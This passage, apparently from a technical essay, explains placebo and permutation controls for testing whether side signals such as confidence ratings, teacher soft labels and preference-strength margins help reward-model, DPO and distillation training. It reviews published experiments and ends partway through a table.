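The same paper also used uninformative labels. In its DPO experiments, the researchers took two correct responses to each prompt and marked one at random as preferred. All policies started from a checkpoint that had already trained on the responses in every arm's pairs, so no arm benefited from seeing more text. With reward models, this control makes sense only for pairs added to an existing dataset, since a model trained only on random labels would score about 50%. It is also a harsh placebo, since a random label acts, on average, like label smoothing with ε = 0.5.

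A compute-matched run tests the simpler possibility that the new method gains only from more training. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) lists four differences between a baseline language-model agent and one with an auxiliary loss for predictions: the prompt format, the writing of the prediction, an extra training update and the content of the signal. When the researchers shuffled the correct predictions among contexts, the agent scored 76.0%, matching the agent trained on correctly placed ones. The pairing of prediction and context therefore can't explain the gain, and the most likely cause is the extra update on text in the right format. Testing whether an ordinary update of the same size works as well requires a compute-matched run in addition to the shuffled one.

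### Links with length, topic and annotator

Suppose annotators give an average rating of 2.6 when one response is much longer than the other and 1.8 when the lengths are similar. Suppose also that the two cases are equally common and the ratings contain no other information. Fully permuting the ratings gives both kinds of pair an average of 2.2. If the test labels share the annotators' bias toward length, the real ratings will outperform the shuffled ones only because they reflect length.

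Shuffling the ratings within bands of similar length difference preserves the averages of 2.6 and 1.8, so in this example the reward model should do as well as it does with the real ratings. The team can use several controls to break down its gain further. The following accuracies are invented and extend the first example.

| Arm | Accuracy | Gain over the row above | What the gain reflects |
|---|---|---|---|
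| Baseline | 70.0% | | |
| Constant rating | 71.5% | 1.5 | Average level of the ratings |
| Full permutation | 72.0% | 0.5 | Spread of the ratings |
| Permutation within length bands | 72.8% | 0.8 | Link between ratings and length |
| Real ratings | 73.0% | 0.2 | Everything else about the pair |

The signal gain over the full permutation is 1 point, of which 0.8 comes through length. Whether those 0.8 points count as information about preferences is partly a matter of judgment. People may want longer answers to some questions, in which case the reward model should learn the link with length as part of their preferences. A team that regards length as a bias will subtract those 0.8 points.

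Stratifying by annotator raises a similar problem. If careful annotators give higher ratings than careless ones, shuffling ratings within each annotator's pairs preserves the information about who is reliable. The comparison then shows whether annotators' ratings distinguish among their own pairs. A team that also wants to count the benefit of identifying reliable annotators needs the full permutation as well.

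### Conditional permutation and randomization

Statisticians have studied the same problem as a test of conditional independence. Let S be the rating, Y the preference that the reward model should predict, and Z the traits to control for, such as length and topic. The null hypothesis is that S adds no information about Y once Z is known. *The conditional permutation test for independence while controlling for confounders* (Berrett, Wang and colleagues, 2018) explains that S and Y can be strongly associated even when this hypothesis is true, because both depend on Z. A full permutation of S breaks its link with Z, so the shuffled data differ from the real data even when the null hypothesis is true.

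Harris and Miller (2023), in *Conditional Randomization Tests for Behavioral and Neural Time Series*, describe this as testing a stronger null hypothesis than intended. One of their simulations tests whether a subject who presses a button for rewards can see a stimulus. The timing of the stimulus depends on earlier presses, so the two are linked even if the subject sees nothing. Harris and Miller therefore redrew the stimulus times so that they stayed consistent with the recorded presses and rewards. At the 5% level, this test wrongly detected sight in 45 of 1,000 simulations of a subject who noticed only the rewards, and correctly detected it in 997 of 1,000 simulations of a subject who responded to the stimulus.

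When Z has a few distinct values, shuffling within each value is enough. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) calls this a local permutation test. Length is closer to continuous, so researchers have to group it into bands. The test is then only approximate, because the pairs with the largest length differences within a band may still have the highest ratings. Narrower bands reduce this problem but leave fewer pairs to shuffle in each band. If researchers stratified by length, topic, annotator and tone together, almost every pair would be alone in its stratum.

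In *Panning for Gold* (2016), Candès and colleagues avoid strata with the conditional randomization test. It requires a model of how S depends on Z. For each pair, the researcher draws a new rating from the distribution that this model predicts for a pair with those traits, then recomputes the result of interest. After K such replacements, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of replacements that score at least as high as the real ratings) / (K + 1).

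For a reward model, the score would be held-out accuracy after training. The team could predict ratings from length difference, topic and annotator, which are available for every rated pair.

The conditional permutation test of Berrett and colleagues uses the same model but keeps the original list of ratings. It reassigns these ratings among the pairs, giving a higher probability to arrangements in which each pair's rating is plausible for its traits. In an invented example, pair A has a large length difference and a rating of 3, and pair B has a small difference and a rating of 1. Among pairs with a large difference, 60% have a rating of 3 and 10% have a 1; among those with a small difference, 20% have a 3 and 50% have a 1. The original arrangement has a weight of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, and the swapped one has a weight of 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. The test therefore swaps the ratings with probability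 0.02/0.32, or about 6%, whereas a full permutation of these two pairs would swap them half the time.

Both tests depend on the model of the ratings. If that model omits a trait, such as how confident a response sounds, the ratings' link with that trait counts toward the signal gain. Berrett and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, errors in the model produce no more extra false positives with their test than with conditional randomization. They also cite a proof by Shah and Peters that, for continuous variables, no test can both limit false positives under every form of conditional independence and detect any dependence better than chance, so some outside assumption is unavoidable.

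The larger obstacle for reward models is computing time, since every replacement requires another training run and, with K = 19, the smallest possible p-value is 0.05. Even for a small simulation with 400 observations of 600 variables, *Panning for Gold* reports roughly three years of serial computing time, about 5,000 times as much as for the paper's alternative method. An audit like that of Khorasani and colleagues, with length added as a control, requires no retraining. It would establish that the ratings contain information, though a particular loss might still fail to use it.

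### A placebo that contained a real difference

Imperfect matching undermined a placebo in the preregistered study *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, November 2026). Naboulsi trained a simple preference model on four surface features of a response: the number of citations, their format, how plausible the author names looked, and how plausible the venues looked. The model had no information about whether the cited works existed. On 3,600 pairs from a model family it had not trained on, it preferred the instruction-tuned model's response to the untuned base model's 85.78% of the time.

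The placebo compared responses from two intermediate stages of the same model's development, one after supervised fine-tuning and one after DPO. A rate near 50% would have indicated that the preference model had no built-in bias toward later stages. The actual rate was 64.71%, but the average number of citations per response had also risen between the two stages, from 0.758 to 1.329. The placebo therefore could not distinguish a built-in bias from the detection of a real increase in citations.

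| Pairs included | Tuned over base model | Placebo: DPO over fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 85.78% | 64.71% |
| Citation counts within one of each other | 78.76% | 58.08% |
| Equal citation counts | 51.55% | 50.35% |

Naboulsi registered a control that kept only pairs whose citation counts differed by at most one. The base model averaged 0.09 citations per response and the tuned model 1.31, so the control did not remove the most common difference, between no citation and one. Keeping only pairs with equal counts lowered the placebo rate to 50.35%, with a 95% interval that includes 50%, and also removed most of the main preference. A control for length would fail in the same way as the registered control if its bands were too wide.

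The number of citations thus accounts for almost all of the preference for tuned responses. The 51.55% makes the evidence on the other three features look stronger than it is. Only 904 pairs had equal counts, and 856 of those were ties, presumably mostly because neither response cited anything. The preference model picked a winner in the other 48 pairs and chose the tuned model in 38 of them. Exact matching was also added only after the registered control had proved too loose. A team can look for this kind of failure before training anything by checking whether its placebo signal is still associated with traits that the shuffle should have removed.

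### Shuffling names within an item

When several annotators respond to the same item, researchers can use the item as the stratum. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) did this in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* to find out whether annotators have lasting habits in how they explain their decisions. They used two datasets, each with four annotators who wrote a short explanation for each decision. In VariErr, annotators judged whether one sentence follows from another, and in R2 they scored how closely two questions match in meaning.

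The researchers measured 20 features of every explanation, including its length, its use of words like "might", and how much it quoted the input. For each feature they calculated η², the share of its variation explained by differences between annotators. VariErr lacks some annotations, which could distort η² if, for example, some annotators skipped a subject that calls for long explanations. So the researchers kept each item's explanations and labels in place and randomly reassigned the annotators' names among them, which removes only the connection between one person's explanations across different items.

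Over 5,000 such permutations, the average η² on VariErr was 0.00645, compared with 0.0385 for the real names. On R2 it was 0.00745, compared with 0.1291. The permuted values are slightly above zero because any grouping of a finite sample produces some differences by chance. No permutation matched the real data, so the p-value is 0.0002, the smallest that 5,000 permutations allow. After correction for multiple tests, 15 of the 20 features on VariErr and 18 on R2 remained above their permuted values.

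This shuffle is a sound placebo for testing whether annotators differ consistently when they respond to the same material, but it doesn't fully separate writing style from labeling habits. One VariErr annotator chose "neutral" more often than the others, and a neutral label may call for more cautious wording. Because each label moved with its explanation, the shuffle removed this labeling habit along with any stylistic habits. Shuffling names only among annotators who gave an item the same label would separate the two.

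Five thousand permutations were feasible because each one required recalculating only 20 numbers. Ordinary preference data usually don't allow a within-item shuffle because most pairs have a single annotator. A team that wants to test annotator identity as a side signal would first need multiple annotators to judge some of the same pairs.

### Signals computed from the text

Stratifying by more and more traits of a pair eventually means holding the whole text constant. Information theory has a measure for what a signal adds in that case. If X is everything already known about a pair, the conditional mutual information between the preference Y and the signal S is

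I(Y; S | X) = H(Y | X) − H(Y | X, S),

where H is the average remaining uncertainty in bits. Suppose that, given the text and the recorded label, a second annotator agrees with the label 75% of the time. The uncertainty about the second annotator's choice is 0.811 bits. If confidence ratings divide these pairs into two equal groups with agreement of 90% and 60%, the average uncertainty falls to 0.720 bits, so the ratings contribute 0.091 bits. After shuffling, both groups would have 75% agreement on average and the contribution would be zero.

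By this measure, a signal computed from the text, such as the difference in length between two responses or another reward model's score, never adds information. The text determines the signal, so H(Y | X, S) equals H(Y | X). Such signals can still help a reward model, because a network with limited capacity and training may not learn the computation from the text alone.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, proposed a measure that accounts for this. Their motivating case is an encrypted message. In Shannon's sense it contains as much information about the sender's plans as the plain text does, but a reader who cannot break the code learns nothing from it. Xu and colleagues therefore restrict the reader to a set of prediction functions, V, for example all the functions that a certain network can represent. The remaining uncertainty,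 H_V(Y | X), is the lowest average of −log f[X](Y) that any function f in this set can achieve. The usable information is

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X),

where H_V(Y) is the uncertainty without any input. If V contains every possible function, this reduces to ordinary mutual information. With a restricted V, computation can increase usable information, as decrypting the message does. If X and Y are independent, the usable information is zero for any V. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) applies the same idea to the internal representations of networks, which may encode an answer in a form too nonlinear for a simple model to read.

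Estimating usable information requires training two models. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta, 2021) fine-tuned one model with the input text and another with an empty input, then compared their average loss on held-out data. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) extended the method to information beyond a baseline. It trained one model on the baseline features plus the new ones and another on the baseline features plus a row of zeros. The zeros serve the same purpose as the constant control in the table of controls.

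Zhang, Behzad and colleagues applied these measures to preferences from Reddit, using T5-base, a small language model. The two responses provided 0.117 bits of usable information about which one readers preferred. The difference in length alone provided 0.066 bits, more than half that amount. The text added 0.069 bits once the model had the length difference. In these data, a side signal that only tracked length could easily look like a preference signal.

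Adding the last two figures gives 0.135 bits for the text and the length difference together, which is 0.018 bits more than for the text alone. Under Shannon's measure, this surplus would be zero because the length difference is a function of the text. T5-base evidently did better when it received the length difference than when it had to compute it from the text. The surplus is small, but it exceeds the 0.01 bits that Zhang, Behzad and colleagues allowed for estimation error.

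These estimates still need a placebo. Usable information depends on the best function in V, which regularization doesn't change as long as V stays the same, but an estimate uses whatever function training found. Ethayarajh and colleagues observed that, after ten passes through a dataset of sentence pairs, the estimate had dropped to its lowest value for all four models, while accuracy was only slightly below its peak. The models were assigning lower probability to correct answers long before they began to give wrong ones. A signal that only limited this overfitting would also raise the estimate, so the model given the real signal should be compared with one given the same signal shuffled.

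A reward model usually has no access to the side signal when it scores new text. Confidence ratings, for example, exist only for the training pairs, so they can help only by making the model learn a better function of the text. Usable information can show that the ratings contain something useful to learn, and the signal gain measures how much of it the reward model learned. Soft labels from a larger teacher model contain no Shannon information beyond the text, so any benefit beyond regularization has to come from computation the teacher has already done.

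## How knowledge distillation research tested the same question

In knowledge distillation, researchers train a teacher network, then train a student network to match the teacher's output probabilities. The student often makes fewer errors than it would if trained on hard labels, which put all the probability on one answer. For a photo of a tiger, a hard label gives "tiger" a probability of 1, while a teacher might give "tiger" 0.80, "lion" 0.15, "wolf" 0.04 and "pickup truck" 0.01.

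The teacher's probabilities may carry information about each photo, for instance that a particular tiger looks a little like a lion. Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues, who popularized distillation, called such information "dark knowledge". Or the probabilities may help only because they are softer than hard labels, in which case label smoothing should work as well. Confidence ratings raise the same question for a reward model, and distillation researchers have run controls for it since at least 2018.

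### Born-Again Networks

Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues (2018), in *Born-Again Neural Networks*, gave students the same architecture as their teachers, so no student could benefit from a larger teacher. They trained DenseNets, a type of image network, to sort the small photos in the CIFAR-100 dataset into 100 classes. Students trained only on their teachers' probabilities made fewer errors than the teachers at all four network sizes.

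To find out why, Furlanello and colleagues looked at the gradient of the loss. For each class it equals q − p, where q is the student's probability and p the teacher's. The term for the correct class resembles ordinary training with a weight on each photo, because p is near 1 when the teacher is confident and lower when it isn't. What the teacher has learned about similarities between classes can reach the student only through the other 99 terms. The researchers designed two controls based on this split between the correct-class term and the rest.

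Confidence weighting discards all of the teacher's probabilities for a photo except the highest. The student trains on hard labels, and each photo's loss gets a weight equal to the teacher's top probability divided by the sum of the top probabilities in the batch. In a batch of two photos with top probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, the weights would be 0.6 and 0.4.

The permutation control leaves the top probability in place and shuffles the rest among the other classes. The tiger photo might get 0.80 for "tiger", 0.01 for "lion", 0.15 for "wolf" and 0.04 for "pickup truck". The student can still learn how confident the teacher was, but not which classes look alike.

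The table gives the error rates on CIFAR-100.

| DenseNet | Teacher (hard labels) | Full distillation | Distillation plus hard labels | Confidence weighting | Permuted probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 112-33 | 18.25% | 16.95% | 17.68% | 17.84% | 17.84% |
| 90-60 | 17.69% | 16.69% | 16.93% | 17.42% | 17.43% |
| 80-80 | 17.16% | 16.36% | 16.50% | 17.16% | 16.84% |
| 80-120 | 16.87% | 16.00% | 16.41% | 17.12% | 16.34% |
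| Average | 17.49% | 16.50% | 16.88% | 17.39% | 17.11% |

On average, full distillation lowered the error rate by 0.99 points, permuted probabilities by 0.38 and confidence weighting by 0.11. About 60% of the benefit therefore depended on assigning the smaller probabilities to the right classes. Furlanello and colleagues write that confidence weighting helped three of the four networks, but their table shows that it helped two, made no difference to one and hurt one.

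These differences are small compared with the variation between runs. The paper lists a second set of distilled students that differ from the first only in their random seed. The smallest student had an error rate of 16.95% in the first set and 17.61% in the second, a difference of 0.66 points, which is larger than any gain from permuted probabilities.

The 0.38-point gain that remained after permutation is also not a pure placebo gain, because every photo kept its own top class and top probability. If the permutation changed at every step, the average target would spread the remaining probability evenly over the other classes, which is label smoothing by an amount that varies from photo to photo. The gain could come from the average amount of smoothing or from its variation across photos, and the experiment had no arm with uniform smoothing to distinguish these explanations.

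### Poorly trained and made-up teachers

In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation via Label Smoothing Regularization*, Yuan, Tay and colleagues (2019) argued that regularization is at least as important in distillation as information about similar classes. One of their teachers, trained for only one pass through CIFAR-100, classified just 15.48% of test photos correctly. It still raised the accuracy of MobileNetV2, a small image network, from 68.38% to 70.65%. A fully trained teacher of the same kind raised it to 71.05%. ResNet18, a stronger network than MobileNetV2, also improved from 75.87% to 77.28% with MobileNetV2 as its teacher.

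A poor teacher can still be informative, though. A teacher with 15% accuracy has probably learned a fair amount about which photos look alike, since random guessing among 100 classes would be right 1% of the time.

Teacher-free distillation is a cleaner test. In one version, Yuan and colleagues made up a teacher that adds no information to the hard label. It always gives the correct class a probability of 0.99 and divides the rest evenly among the other classes. The researchers then flattened these probabilities with a high temperature, which divides a network's raw scores before they become probabilities. At a temperature of 20, the correct class gets about 1.6% and each of the other 99 classes about 1%.

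| Student | Hard labels | Gain from label smoothing | Gain from made-up teacher | Gain from real teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 68.38% | 0.94 | 2.50 | 2.67 |
| ShuffleNetV2 | 70.34% | 0.49 | 1.75 | 1.71 |
| ResNet18 | 75.87% | 1.39 | 1.49 | 1.32 |

The made-up teacher did about as well as the real ones. The signal gain also depends heavily on the choice of placebo. For MobileNetV2, it is 1.73 points with label smoothing as the placebo and 0.17 points with the made-up teacher, although neither placebo contains any information beyond the label.

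Yuan and colleagues also showed mathematically that label smoothing is the same as distillation from a teacher that gives every class equal probability, so they described distillation as label smoothing with a learned distribution.

### Comparisons at equal smoothness

*When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (Müller, Kornblith and Hinton, 2019) tested whether a distilled student outperforms one trained with uniform label smoothing when their targets are equally soft. Using CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the paper measured the average probability a teacher gave to wrong classes and compared its student with one trained on the same amount of uniform smoothing. Every student of a teacher trained on hard labels beat the smoothed students, which suggests that softness isn't all that matters.

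Müller and colleagues also found that label smoothing can make a network a worse teacher. On handwritten digits, a teacher trained with smoothing had a lower error rate than one trained without it (0.59% against 0.67%), but its student had a higher error rate than the other teacher's student (0.91% against 0.74%). The unsmoothed teacher was trained with dropout, another regularizer, so the labels were not the only difference. On CIFAR-10, however, students of smoothed teachers did no better than students trained directly with label smoothing. Their explanation is that smoothing pushes a teacher to treat all images of a class alike, which erases differences that a student could have learned from.

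Zhang and Sabuncu (2020), in *Self-Distillation as Instance-Specific Label Smoothing*, looked at variation between examples. They adjusted the temperature until distillation gave the correct class an average target of 0.85, then compared distillation with uniform smoothing at the same level. Distillation was more accurate on all three image datasets and with both architectures.

Zhang and Sabuncu then varied the smoothing without using a teacher. Their method, Beta smoothing, draws different amounts of smoothing at random, ranks the photos in each batch by the model's own confidence, and gives the least smoothing to the most confident predictions. It beat uniform smoothing in five of six comparisons, even though it treats all wrong classes alike. When they assigned amounts drawn the same way to photos at random, most of the advantage disappeared. This is the distillation control most similar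 to shuffling a side signal among preference pairs.

Zhang and Sabuncu call their method regularization, but smoothing that varies with a photo's difficulty carries information about that photo. In the terms used for reward models, the gain lost under random assignment is a signal gain. They also report that distillation helped less as the training set grew and as weight decay increased, which they take as evidence for regularization. But the smaller benefit with more training data fits a real signal equally well, as with the margin that Meta dropped for Llama 3.

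Sultan's *Knowledge Distillation ≈ Label Smoothing* (2023) is the most relevant reply for reward models because three of its four text classification tasks have only two possible answers. Sultan points out that, despite the formal similarity between the two methods, label smoothing always pulls predictions toward equal probabilities, whereas a teacher can be more confident than the student would have been on its own.

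Sultan measured confidence by the average entropy of the predictions, which is at most 0.693 for two outcomes. On a paraphrase recognition task, a small language model had an entropy of 0.112 after training on hard labels, 0.690 with label smoothing and 0.055 after distillation from a larger model. An entropy of 0.690 corresponds to probabilities of about 54% and 46%, yet the smoothed model was only 0.7 points less accurate than the one trained on hard labels.

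Distillation from the larger teacher lowered entropy and raised accuracy by 0.5 to 1.0 points on all four tasks, while smoothing raised accuracy on only one. Distillation from the smaller model to the larger one raised entropy on three of the four tasks, so a student's confidence seems to come from its teacher.

Sultan's result is good evidence that distillation doesn't work by making models less confident. It is weaker evidence against regularization in general, since a regularizer can also make a model more confident, as constant margins do. The accuracy gains are uncertain because Sultan used one random seed, and a 1.0-point gain on the paraphrase test amounts to 17 sentence pairs.

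### Uniform teachers and small datasets

A much larger experiment has since revived the case for regularization. In *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) trained more than 4,000 networks. As a placebo, they replaced the teacher's probabilities with equal probabilities for every class and left the rest of the training unchanged. They gave the teacher's part of the loss a weight of 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9, and the table shows the best accuracy among the three weights.

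| Task | No teacher | Real teacher | Uniform teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 95.2% | 95.4% | 95.7% |
| Photos (TinyImageNet, augmented) | 64.0% | 64.4% | 65.7% |
| Spoken commands | 87.0% | 88.7% | 89.2% |
| City sounds | 79.5% | 79.6% | 80.8% |
| Photos (ImageNet) | 68.0% | 70.3% | 68.4% |
| Next character in Shakespeare | 57.4% | 58.3% | 57.8% |

The uniform teacher did better than the real one on four of these six tasks. One reason may be that some of the real teachers' probabilities added little to the labels. The teacher for house numbers classified 99.98% of its training images correctly with almost no loss, and the researchers did not soften its probabilities, so they were nearly hard labels. The Shakespeare teacher predicted only about 72% of its training characters correctly, and it did better than the uniform one. But this can't be the whole explanation, because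 the augmented TinyImageNet teacher classified only 84% of its training photos correctly and still did worse than the uniform one.

The results also show why a placebo needs its own tuning. On augmented TinyImageNet with a weight of 0.9, the real teacher reached 64.2% and the uniform teacher 40.0%, which looks like a 24-point gain from the real teacher's signal. But with a weight of 0.5, the uniform teacher scored 1.3 points higher than the real one.

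Where the students did learn from a real teacher, their agreement with it rose more on its wrong predictions than on its correct ones. On the Shakespeare data, distillation raised agreement by up to 10 points on wrong predictions and just over 2 points on correct ones.

Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, reached the opposite conclusion by varying the amount of data. When the student trained on all of CIFAR-100, label smoothing raised accuracy by 0.47 points and distillation raised it by 2.12. When the student had only a tenth of the photos, smoothing added 0.38 points and distillation added 25.46. Regularization cannot plausibly explain a difference that large. However, the teacher had trained on the full dataset, so it could pass on what it had learned from photos the student never saw.

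The two results are therefore compatible. A teacher may add little beyond regularization if it has seen the same data as its student, but it can add a lot if it has had access to more. An AI judge that labels pairs for a small reward model has usually had access to more data than that model.

### Two outcomes instead of a hundred

A teacher for a reward model gives each pair a single number, the probability that response A beats response B. Since each pair has only one other outcome, there is nothing to permute, and the Born-Again permutation control would be identical to full distillation. There are also no resemblances between classes, which is what "dark knowledge" originally meant. *Trust the uncertain teacher* (2026) observes that even with a handful of classes "the amount of exploitable dark knowledge is inherently limited".

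A single probability can still give a student information about other examples. In *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, Behrens and Zdeborová (2025) had teachers memorize random labels, so the data contained no pattern for a student to find. Students were then trained on the teacher's probabilities for some of the examples and tested on the memorized labels of the others. In one case with three classes, they predicted about 50% of those labels correctly, compared with about 30% for students trained on hard labels.

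The effect also appeared in logistic regression with two outcomes, where it is easy to explain. The teacher was a linear model with 1,600 weights. Each of its scores gives the student one linear equation in those weights, so 1,600 scores are generally enough to reconstruct the teacher exactly. A hard label shows only whether the score was positive or negative, and uniform smoothing adds no further information. But these students recovered memorized noise. A student reward model could likewise learn its teacher's labeling errors, which would be information about the teacher rather than about anyone's preferences.

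To test a teacher's soft labels, a team has to shuffle them across pairs, and it should first convert each one to the teacher's probability for the recorded choice. Suppose annotators chose A, B and A in three pairs, and the teacher's probabilities for A are 0.95, 0.30 and 0.60. Shuffling these numbers directly could give the second pair a probability of 0.95 for A, which reverses its label. The teacher's probabilities for the recorded choices are 0.95, 0.70 and 0.60, and shuffling those changes only how soft each label is.

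When the teacher disagrees with the annotator, it gives the recorded choice a probability below 0.5. Shuffling moves these corrections onto other pairs, most of which probably had the right label, so the permuted arm performs worse for reasons unrelated to the teacher's confidence. Shuffling the pairs where the teacher agrees separately from those where it disagrees keeps the corrections in place, whereas the full shuffle tests the corrections and the confidence together.

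The test also works only if the teacher's probabilities vary. A teacher that fits uniformly smoothed labels perfectly returns the same smoothing on every training pair. A teacher that has memorized hard labels returns those labels, including the wrong ones. The team can avoid both problems by splitting the data and having each teacher score only pairs it didn't train on.

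## Tests of preference strength, response time, gaze and annotator identity

Extra data about a pair can come from the annotators as well as from a teacher model. Annotators can rate how strongly they prefer a response, and annotation software can record how long they took, where they looked and who they are. Researchers have used each of these signals in training and reported gains. Few of these studies include a placebo arm, though several include comparisons that come close to one.

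### Strength ratings in Llama 2 and HelpSteer2-Preference

Meta trained Llama 2's reward models with a margin based on annotators' ratings of how much better the preferred response was. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) reports that the margin improved the accuracy of Meta's helpfulness reward model, especially on pairs whose responses were easier to tell apart. Meta's baseline had no margin, so the gain combines the effect of the ratings with the effect of a higher average margin. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3, but that doesn't separate the two effects either.

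*HelpSteer2-Preference* (2025), a dataset and paper from Nvidia, multiplies the loss on each pair by its strength rating m, which runs from 1 to 3. The loss becomes −m log σ(d), so a pair rated 3 counts three times as much as a pair rated 1. According to Chittepu and colleagues, this worked better than Llama 2's margin. Both methods use the real ratings, so the comparison shows which formula uses them better, not whether they are needed. A placebo arm that shuffled the weights among pairs would test that.

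### Constant and score-based margins

Chittepu and colleagues ran a more useful set of comparisons as baselines for their own method. They trained Llama 3.2 3B with DPO on about 60,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which language models score every response. They used the difference between two responses' scores as the strength of the preference. One arm had no margin, another had a margin of 1 on every pair, and a third used the score difference as the margin.

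Pairwise accuracy was nearly the same for plain DPO (71.15%), DPO with the constant margin (71.18%) and DPO with the score-based margin (71.85%). The policies differed more. UltraRM, a larger reward model, scored the constant-margin policy's responses above plain DPO's 54.9% of the time and the score-margin policy's 61.3% of the time. The score-margin policy therefore gained 11.3 points over the 50% that plain DPO would score against itself. If the constant margin is the placebo, 4.9 of those points are placebo gain and 6.4 are signal gain.

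The researchers repeated these arms under other conditions, which makes it possible to see how stable the split is.

| Condition | Constant margin | Score-based margin | Placebo gain | Signal gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B model | 54.9% | 61.3% | 4.9 | 6.4 |
| 8B model | 55% | 59% | 5 | 4 |
| 3B model, 7,500 pairs | 56% | 60% | 6 | 4 |
| 3B model, 5,000 pairs | 53.1% | 56.9% | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| 3B model, two passes through the data | 57.6% | 56.1% | 7.6 | −1.5 |
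| 3B model, independent judge | 59.4% | 62.8% | 9.4 | 3.4 |

The last row matters because UltraRM was trained on UltraFeedback, which also supplied the margins. A policy that fits the dataset's scores more closely may score higher with UltraRM for that reason alone. With Skywork-Reward-V2 as the judge, the constant margin accounts for about three quarters of the total gain, compared with less than half with UltraRM. This row comes from one training run, so the exact share is uncertain. On AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares each policy with a fixed reference and the score corrects for length, plain DPO and the constant margin both reached 11.7%. The score-based margin reached 12.4%, a difference within the error range.

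The advantage of real scores also disappeared when training lasted two passes instead of one. The constant-margin policy improved, while the score-margin policy got worse, possibly because large margins keep pushing the policy after it has learned what it can from the strong pairs.

However, a margin of 1 is not an ideal placebo. It may differ from the average score difference, and it doesn't vary as the score differences do. That variation can affect training by itself. An arm with shuffled score differences would match both their average and their spread, but the comparisons don't include one.

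The method from *HelpSteer2-Preference*, which multiplies the loss by the score difference, reached 72.05% accuracy, slightly higher than any of the margins. Its win rate on generation was only 53.7%, lower than the constant margin's.

### Labels for which of two preferences is stronger

People find it hard to use a rating scale consistently, so Chittepu and colleagues proposed asking annotators to compare two preferences and mark the stronger one. For example, an annotator might mark the preference for a correct answer over a wrong one as stronger than the preference for a good summary over a slightly worse one.

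Their method, DPO-PoP (for "preference over preference"), uses the weaker pair's current reward gap as a margin for the stronger pair. If d_s is the stronger pair's gap and d_w the weaker pair's, the loss is

−log σ(d_s − d_w).

With gaps of 1.0 and 0.8, the push on the stronger pair is 0.45, compared with 0.27 under the ordinary loss. The weaker pair supplies only the margin, and its gap is not a target of the training step. For stability, the researchers compute d_w with a slowly updated copy of the policy and limit it to between 0 and 10. The margins grow with the gaps during training, so the loss flattens out more slowly than the ordinary one.

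They generated the labels from UltraFeedback's scores and tried two ways of choosing which preferences to compare. The random variant draws two pairs at random and trains on the stronger one, so it trains often on pairs that are stronger than most others and almost never on the weakest. The iterative variant matches every pair with two weaker ones, so each pair is the stronger one equally often.

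| Method | Pairwise accuracy | Correlation with score differences | Win rate over plain DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 71.15% | 0.29 | 50% |
| Score-based margin | 71.85% | 0.34 | 61.3% |
| DPO-PoP, iterative | 79.97% | 0.24 | 57.8% |
| DPO-PoP, random | 71.09% | 0.36 | 62.4% |

The iterative variant's accuracy is almost nine points above plain DPO's, a very large gain for this field. To test whether the strength labels caused this gain, Chittepu and colleagues flipped each label with probability ε. At ε = 0.5, the labels carry no information about which preference is stronger. Both variants' win rates and correlations fell, and the random variant's accuracy dropped slightly, but the iterative variant's accuracy rose slightly.

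The researchers conclude that the method's accuracy gain may come mainly from the sampling structure, which includes many comparisons among weak preferences, rather than from the strength labels. They think the flipped labels reduce overfitting by adding noise to those comparisons. It is rare for a team's own control to show that its largest gain didn't depend on the signal it set out to test.

Flipping the labels still leaves some score information in the iterative variant, because the researchers had already used the scores to match every pair with weaker ones. A flip also changes which of the two matched pairs gets trained on. Suppose the weaker pairs were picked at random, and let q be the share of the dataset that a given pair is stronger than. With correct labels, every pair gets trained on twice. With random labels, a pair gets trained on 1 + log(1/q) times on average, which is 3.3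 times for a pair near the bottom (q = 0.1) and 1.1 times for one near the top (q = 0.9). The "uninformative" arm thus concentrates training on weak preferences, and it can do so only because the scores determined the matches.

The random variant at ε = 0.5 is a cleaner placebo because the scores affect neither its matching nor its labels. Its accuracy stayed near 71%. Training on every pair equally often can't explain the gain either, since plain DPO also does that and its accuracy fell to 68.4% after two passes. The extra nine points therefore seem to depend on the score information used to choose the comparisons.

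It is less clear that this information concerns preferences. The iterative variant gained accuracy on pairs with small score differences and lost some on pairs with large ones. When two responses have nearly equal scores, the label is weak evidence of quality, and a model that predicts it well may have learned some regularity in how the dataset was built. On RewardBench, the same model rose from 75.7% to 87.7% on ordinary chat but fell from 75.9% to 69.8% on reasoning, for an overall gain of 1.3 points.

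A second noise experiment complicates the win-rate result. The researchers flipped labels more often when two preferences had similar strength, and a temperature controlled the amount of noise. At a temperature of 16, two preferences whose score differences are 2 points apart keep their correct order only 53% of the time, so the labels are nearly random. The iterative variant's accuracy rose from 80.6% at a temperature of 1 to 84.3% at 16, in line with the first experiment. But the random variant's win rate, which should have fallen, rose from 56% to 59%. Chittepu and colleagues describe this as robustness to annotator noise. It could equally mean that the strength labels matter less to the policy than the first experiment suggested.

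### Doubled training data

DPO-PoP also trains on two comparisons for every original pair, so it takes 7,595 optimizer steps instead of 3,790, with no additional preferences. To control for the extra steps, Chittepu and colleagues gave the baselines a second pass through the data. Accuracy fell in every baseline, and their best win rate was 59.5%, below the random variant's 62.4%. Extra steps alone are therefore a poor explanation for the random variant's result on the full dataset.

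With little data, they are a better one. The researchers trained on 7,500 pairs and varied k, the number of comparisons per pair. At k = 1, DPO-PoP takes about as many steps as one ordinary pass.

| Method, 7,500 pairs | Win rate over plain DPO |
|---|---|
| Constant margin, one pass | 56% |
| Score-based margin, one pass | 60% |
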